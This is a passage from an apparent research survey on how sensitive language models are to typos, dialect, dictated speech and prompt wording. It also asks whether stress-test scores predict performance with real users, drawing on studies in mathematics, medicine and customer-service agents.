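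On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6 to 1.8 percent because the model copied stray spaces from the prompt into its code. One program contained "i nt" instead of "int", so it couldn't run. Hu and colleagues altered only the written task descriptions and left the code in the prompts intact. None of their typing errors lowered scores by more than 2.5 points on average. They used different models and milder edits, but the contrast suggests that most of Llama's drop came from copying errors rather than from failing to understand the task.

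Scoring can also hide sensitivity. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and count the most likely one as its choice, instead of reading the answer it writes. This avoids formatting problems, but Sadrieh points out that a deployed model usually has to write an answer without such a list. The correct option may stay slightly more likely than the others while the text the model would write changes substantially. Formatting failures can matter too, for example when another program has to read the answer.

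The best evidence that this sensitivity is more than an artefact comes from Hu and colleagues, who examined 20 failures individually. None came from the answer's format, but in three the conversational rewrite had changed the meaning of the problem, so 17 is the better estimate of real failures.

Changes in meaning affected the results for terse rewrites the most. A model used as a judge classified only 73 percent of them as keeping the original question's meaning, compared with 89 percent of the conversational rewrites. Counting only the rewrites that kept the meaning, the average loss fell to 14.9 percent for terse rewrites, but only from 7.4 to 7.0 percent for conversational ones. About a third of the loss measured for terse rewrites, the worst result, therefore came from rewrites that had changed the question.

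### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to work out what a damaged word should be. Hu and colleagues tested this by running Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode off and on. Romanou and colleagues tested the three most harmful word-level edits on Claude Opus 4.5, asking it to write out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with no reasoning and with a high level of it. The table shows the losses in percentage points.

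| Model | Edit | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Random letter replaced | 7.3 | None measurable |
| Qwen3-8B | Adjacent key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Conversational speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Speech rewritten tersely | 27.0 | 33.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Typos, deleted words and extra spaces | 2.8 | 2.4 |
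| GPT-5.4 | Adjacent key | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Two letters swapped | 5.0 | 8.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, reasoning removed most of the damage from typing errors but little of the damage from spoken phrasing. A possible explanation is that the model can use context to recognize "paoer" as "paper" but can't recover a fact that a rewrite has dropped or attached to the wrong object. With 164 problems, each one counts for 0.6 points, and the difference for conversational speech is only one or two problems.

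The benefit didn't carry over to the commercial models. Claude became slightly more accurate on every version, but its loss shrank by only 0.4 points. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did worse on misspelled questions and almost the same on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on only about 100 questions per benchmark, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even so, their results make it hard to recommend reasoning as a general way to reduce the effect of typos.

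Reasoning can still be worth using because it often raises accuracy overall. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on unaltered mathematics problems rose from 42 to 90 percent. Its score fell to 70 percent on problems with swapped letters, but that was still far above the 42 percent it scored on unaltered problems without step-by-step reasoning. Users benefit mostly from higher accuracy on messy text, rather than from a smaller drop between clean and messy text.

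### Asking the model to repair the question

Developers can also have software correct a question before the model answers it. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. When the errors came from adjacent keys, a spelling corrector closed 30 percent of the gap on BoolQ and 13 percent on GSM8K. When letters were swapped, it lowered both scores because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong one.

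Having Llama itself repair the text was riskier. It closed half the gap for adjacent-key errors on GSM8K, but on BoolQ it rewrote parts of the passage that contained the answer, and accuracy fell from 73 to 13 percent. Using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, for the repairs was safer. It closed the whole gap for adjacent-key errors on BoolQ but had no effect in the other three tests.

The results resemble those from translation, where correction helped with heavy artificial errors but harmed real Reddit posts. A wrong correction can be worse than a typo because it leaves no sign that anything is missing. Hu and colleagues similarly advise developers of dictation software to remove as little as possible and not to restructure what the speaker said.

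### Light fine-tuning on altered questions

Hu and colleagues also tried to remove the sensitivity through training. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer clean questions, kept the correct answers, and trained the same model to give those answers to the spoken versions. To save computation, they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Training | Clean | Conversational speech | Prepared speech |
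|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Stronger LoRA setting | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Weaker LoRA setting | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Weaker setting, internal states aligned | 60.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

The stronger setting mainly lowered the clean score. The weaker one preserved most of the clean score but slightly lowered accuracy on speech. In the last row, Hu and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the model's internal states for the clean and spoken versions, which didn't help.

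They conclude that light training can't remove the problem, but their evidence shows only that a few settings of one method failed on one model. Training on paraphrases worked much better in the RetiJev pilot, but that model had learned its task from one style of note, whereas Llama had already seen many ways of asking a question.

### Training on many phrasings at once

Sadrieh tackled the harder problem of making models less sensitive to the wording of instructions for tasks outside their training data. The training examples came from 48 datasets and the test examples from 11 others. Each dataset had several human-written prompt templates that presented the same example in different words.

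The experiments first help to explain why choosing a better prompt isn't enough. In the toy table, all four versions have 50 percent accuracy, so no version is best overall. But question 2 needs the clean or reworded version, and question 3 needs one of the others. Sadrieh measures how much of the sensitivity depends on such combinations:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst version overall) / (average gap between the best and worst version of each question)

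toy example: 1 − 0 / 0.5 = 100%

The share averaged 54 percent in the trained models. It was only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where a few templates worked badly for nearly every question, but more than 70 percent on some other tasks. A developer who picks the template with the highest average score would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place.

The usual remedy is to train on several phrasings together. At each step, every phrasing produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter, and training normally averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57 percent of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

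Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20 percent of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values to find the direction with the greater total push.
3. Average only the values that push in that direction.

Suppose four phrasings give one parameter the values +0.4, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.5, and all four survive the first step:

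ordinary average = (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.075

Prompt-TIES = (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.27

The parameter now moves further in the direction most phrasings support. A variant, Prompt-DARE, randomly drops 20 percent of the values in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh calculated how much each question's score varied across templates, excluding questions the model failed under every template because they would have made weak models look robust. The two methods nearly halved this variance in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of overall accuracy.

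Other training methods mostly raised accuracy without reliably making individual answers more consistent. Mixing different phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy. A consistency penalty like the one in the medical-image experiments worked less well because the agreement it produced on the training tasks did not carry over to new ones.

Sadrieh's result is more encouraging than Hu and colleagues', but it applies to very small, fully fine-tuned models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Sadrieh also trained two 8-billion-parameter models using LoRA, but does not claim the same benefit for them. Because the larger models differed in both size and training method, the experiment can't show which limits the benefit. Sadrieh's method also needs more memory because it keeps a separate gradient for every phrasing.

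The templates vary the wording and arrangement of an instruction but contain no deliberate typos, dialect or features of dictated speech. Halving the variance across them is good evidence that training can reduce sensitivity to the wording of instructions. It doesn't establish that the same training would help when a user misspells a word or dictates a long, disordered request.

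## Do stress-test scores predict performance with real people?

Training a model to be less sensitive to altered requests helps users only if the altered requests resemble the ones users write and wording was causing their problems. Developers who rely on a stress test usually assume that models with higher scores will do better with users, and that the failures the test finds also occur in ordinary use. Either assumption can be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

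### Two claims about a test

To check the first claim, researchers need several models, each with a stress-test score and a success rate with real people. They also need clean scores, because better models tend to do better on every test. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Clean test | Stress test | Success with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 78% | 66% |
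| C | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| D | 75% | 71% | 60% |

For n models, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

stress test and users: 1 − 6 × 6 / (4 × 15) = 0.4

clean test and users: 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The stress test somewhat predicts success with users, but the clean test predicts it better. A developer choosing among these four models would do better to ignore the stress test. A real study would need far more than four models.

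The second claim requires records of what users write. For each kind of variation:

extra failures = share of messages that contain it × rise in the failure rate when it is present

A stress test with realistic edits can be used to estimate how much a kind of variation raises the failure rate, but it can't be used to estimate how common that variation is. The overall effect depends on both. A variation that raises the failure rate by 20 points but appears in one message in 1,000 adds 0.02 points to the overall failure rate. One that raises it by 3 points and appears in 40 percent of messages adds 1.2 points, 60 times as much.

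### Do artificial typos act like human ones?

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors. It picks words to alter in proportion to the square root of their length, and is more likely to change letters later in a word. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for the text's language, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It does not change numbers.

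The researchers compared MulTypo with a naive program that makes the same kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language judged 15 sentences from each program. On average, the English judges found 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences natural and 4.8 of the naive program's. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages in the results table, all except Arabic. The text describes ratings for only seven languages, and Arabic is the exception there too. The judges saw no sentences with genuine typos, so the study can't show how many of those they would have found natural.

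The researchers then gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, questions with typos from each program. In a third version, they inserted misspellings that people had made on Wikipedia. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over four languages, when 10 or 70 percent of the words had typos.

| Source of typos | Reading, 10% | Reading, 70% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
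| Naive program | 74.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 73.1 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 76.6 | 61.9 | 53.8 | 38.8 |

Across five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo's errors did less damage than both the naive errors and the Wikipedia errors in 12 of 15 comparisons. When typos were dense, the Wikipedia errors were about as harmful as the naive ones. Typos that look natural to people therefore don't necessarily affect a model as much as real ones do. The paper, however, concludes that the damage from MulTypo's errors generally lies between that of the other two, and treats this as support for their realism.

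Part of the difference may arise because some edits in the Wikipedia collection replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which could change the meaning of a question. MulTypo also protects numbers from changes, which may have helped it in mathematics if the other methods did not.

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, also found human misspellings the most harmful. They tested six open models on mathematics questions with random punctuation, typos that a search had selected to mislead a model, and human misspellings from the same Wikipedia collection. The human misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8 percent. The typos selected by search did only slightly more harm than the lightest punctuation noise, perhaps because they were ready-made and didn't target each new model's weaknesses.

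Alavi and colleagues also had each model answer each question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. Averaged over all conditions, this raised accuracy from 65.8 to 77.4 percent, but it didn't close the gap between clean and altered questions. Even with 25 answers, the Wikipedia errors typically turned more than a tenth of correct results into wrong ones.

These tests use errors that people make, but a program decides where the errors go and how many there are, so the resulting messages are not ones that people wrote. Even a typo rate of 10 percent of words is five times the rate of misspellings in the Reddit posts that Peters and Martins studied. Dialect benchmarks written by speakers have more realistic wording, but they still consist of set problems with known answers. So do the tests in which Romanou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues altered existing questions.

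### Stress tests based on patients' messages

Researchers have studied realistic variation especially closely in medicine, where they can compare a model's advice with a doctor's. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered medical questions from Reddit and patient questions that accompanied cancer summaries written by GPT-4. Two of their nine edits changed or removed the patient's gender. The others changed the language, for example by adding hedges such as "maybe", expressive words such as "wow" and "really", typos or extra spaces.

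Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered every version. A smaller model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. A model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. The table shows the remaining differences in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

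| Edit | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy didn't change, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed the increase in dangerous advice. Still, the results don't show how often a hospital's patients would receive such advice. A language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, and the researchers say they wanted to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur.

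In a second experiment, models diagnosed patients played by another model. Each of the seven edits lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. In one setting, accuracy fell 7.0 points with typos, 8.0 with capital letters and 7.7 with the patient's gender swapped. The losses were similar even though the edits were very different, which suggests that part of the drop may come from something other than the edits.

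### Would a doctor's advice change too?

If an edit also changes doctors' advice, it may have altered the medical facts. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave original and altered cases to 36 medical students as well as four models. They concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more. Their evidence is a measure of how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the altered one:

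mutual information = sum over answer pairs (a, b) of P(a, b) × log₂(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

This measure can make a stable model look unstable. Suppose a model advises against managing at home in every case, before and after the edit. It never changes its answer, but its mutual information is 1 × log₂(1 / (1 × 1)) = 0. A student who recommends managing at home half the time, and changes one answer in ten, scores higher:

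0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53

The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or referral, so their low scores may reflect this uniform advice more than sensitivity to style.

The same study suggests that invariance tests can mislead. GPT-4 turned some cases into conversations and summarised them. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often, while the models' advice hardly changed. An invariance test would count the models as robust, but the researchers suggest that the summaries may have hidden relevant information, which could change the right answer.

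*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, using ten qualified doctors. It treated the majority answer of three doctors to each unaltered case as correct. GPT-4o gave that answer 91.7 percent of the time and individual doctors gave it 90.5 percent of the time, though the doctors had an advantage because their own answers helped form the majority. When the patient's message was edited to be more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points. MedGemma, Google's medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but lost at most 3.6 points under any edit.

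To exclude edits that might have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over two edits of tone and two of gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 32B lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. The selection of cases partly explains the doctors' stability, but the models' losses suggest that some models react to details that doctors would disregard. However, GPT-4o wrote the altered messages, and real patients might express themselves differently.

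Other medical edits are even less like patients' language. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a program that replaces medical terms with supposed synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", a word few patients use. It also replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. In one example, a model still correctly diagnosed a chronic lung disease after words were replaced, but it ignored the requested output format. After the sentences were restructured, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs instead.

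Alkaeed also cites an earlier evaluation in which typos mattered much less than distracting content, at least for the models tested. GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 with three characters altered, while irrelevant sentences lowered Llama 2's performance by 20 percent and Mistral's by 38 percent.

### What happened when the public used a model

Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, then use them for quite different tasks. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows how much performance can change when people are involved. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

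The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

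| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models did well on exam questions, and simulated patients got better results from them than real people did.

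The loss of more than 60 points in naming conditions is far larger than any loss from tone or typos in the medical stress tests. Most of it probably has little to do with language variation. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they didn't always adopt its correct suggestions. Both problems would remain even if the model handled every spelling and dialect perfectly.

The study doesn't measure how much of the loss came from wording, but researchers could use the participants' conversations to separate the causes. They could first rewrite the messages in standard English without adding facts, so that any improvement in the model's replies would be due to wording. Adding the missing symptoms would then show the effect of incomplete information. If a doctor could find the right advice in the model's reply but the participant didn't, the problem would be how the participant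 interpreted or used the advice.

### Simulated users

Real participants are expensive, so developers often test a language model by having another one simulate the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The people and simulators all talked to the same agent, which used GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

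Simulators differed from people in both wording and content. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulators also tended to supply a name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Zhou and colleagues think the simulators' complete and cooperative messages made the agent's work easier. They did not vary wording and content separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference in success rates was due to wording.

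Making a simulator more human is difficult. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini about the differences they had found and asked it to behave more like a person. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The most worrying result for language variation comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. Switching simulators alone changed the tested agent's success rate by up to nine points. Tests with simulated users also understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so developers couldn't correct the results with a fixed adjustment.

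Simulation has worked better in other settings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people received mathematics tutoring or help writing a document. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's judgements on both tasks. They could therefore be useful for comparing assistants, even if their scores are too high or too low overall.

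Stress-test scores are more likely to mispredict performance with real people when developers also train the assistant on simulated conversations, because it may adapt to the simulator's habits. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a gap between how assistants trained this way performed with their training simulator and how they performed with people. The same gap appeared when the researchers tested the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained on, so developers can check for it cheaply before they recruit people.

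Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6 percent to be successful. A stress test could therefore predict the check's results well and people's judgments badly, or the reverse.

### Logs of real requests

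Developers can also build tests from requests people have already sent, and *K-Bench* (2026) describes several. WildBench contains 1,024 difficult tasks selected from more than a million chats. RealClawBench reconstructs 281 tasks from developers' sessions with AI agents, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8 percent of them. Such tests can still leave out part of real use. RealClawBench, for example, includes only requests whose results a program can check.

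*UXBench* (2026) provides some evidence that easier tests can rank models correctly. It uses real queries that are likely to cause failures, and models averaged 45.9 percent on it, compared with 81.8 on WildBench and 84.1 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark drawn from real requests. The models still ranked in broadly the same order. But these benchmarks all test general response quality, so the result doesn't show that a typo or dialect test would also rank models correctly.

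Researchers can see from a log that a misspelled request failed, but not whether the misspelling caused the failure. To find out, they would have to correct the spelling, change nothing else and run the request again. Peters and Martins did something close to this in translation by comparing social-media posts with hand-corrected versions. Similar experiments with chatbot logs would test the second claim directly. To test the first, researchers would need to rank many models on a wording stress test and then observe people using the same models. None of the studies with real or simulated users described here did that.

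### Finding faults without predicting averages

Defenders of stress testing reply that a test can be useful without predicting average performance. A test that reveals one dangerous piece of medical advice gives the developer something to fix, even if it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs. Microsoft's sentiment team, for example, could act on the bugs it found with CheckList without knowing how common they were.

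This is a good defence of using tests to find faults, but realism still matters. Tests can produce many false alarms, as Cho and colleagues' did, so a developer has to check that the model's answer was wrong and that a user could plausibly write the input. The defence also doesn't justify choosing one model over another because it scores three points higher on a stress test, or using failure rates alone to decide which fault to fix first.

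Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use inexpensive simulators to compare systems broadly, test the systems with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the ranking stayed the same. To use this approach for language variation, developers would also need to recruit people who speak the relevant dialects and let them type or dictate as they normally do.
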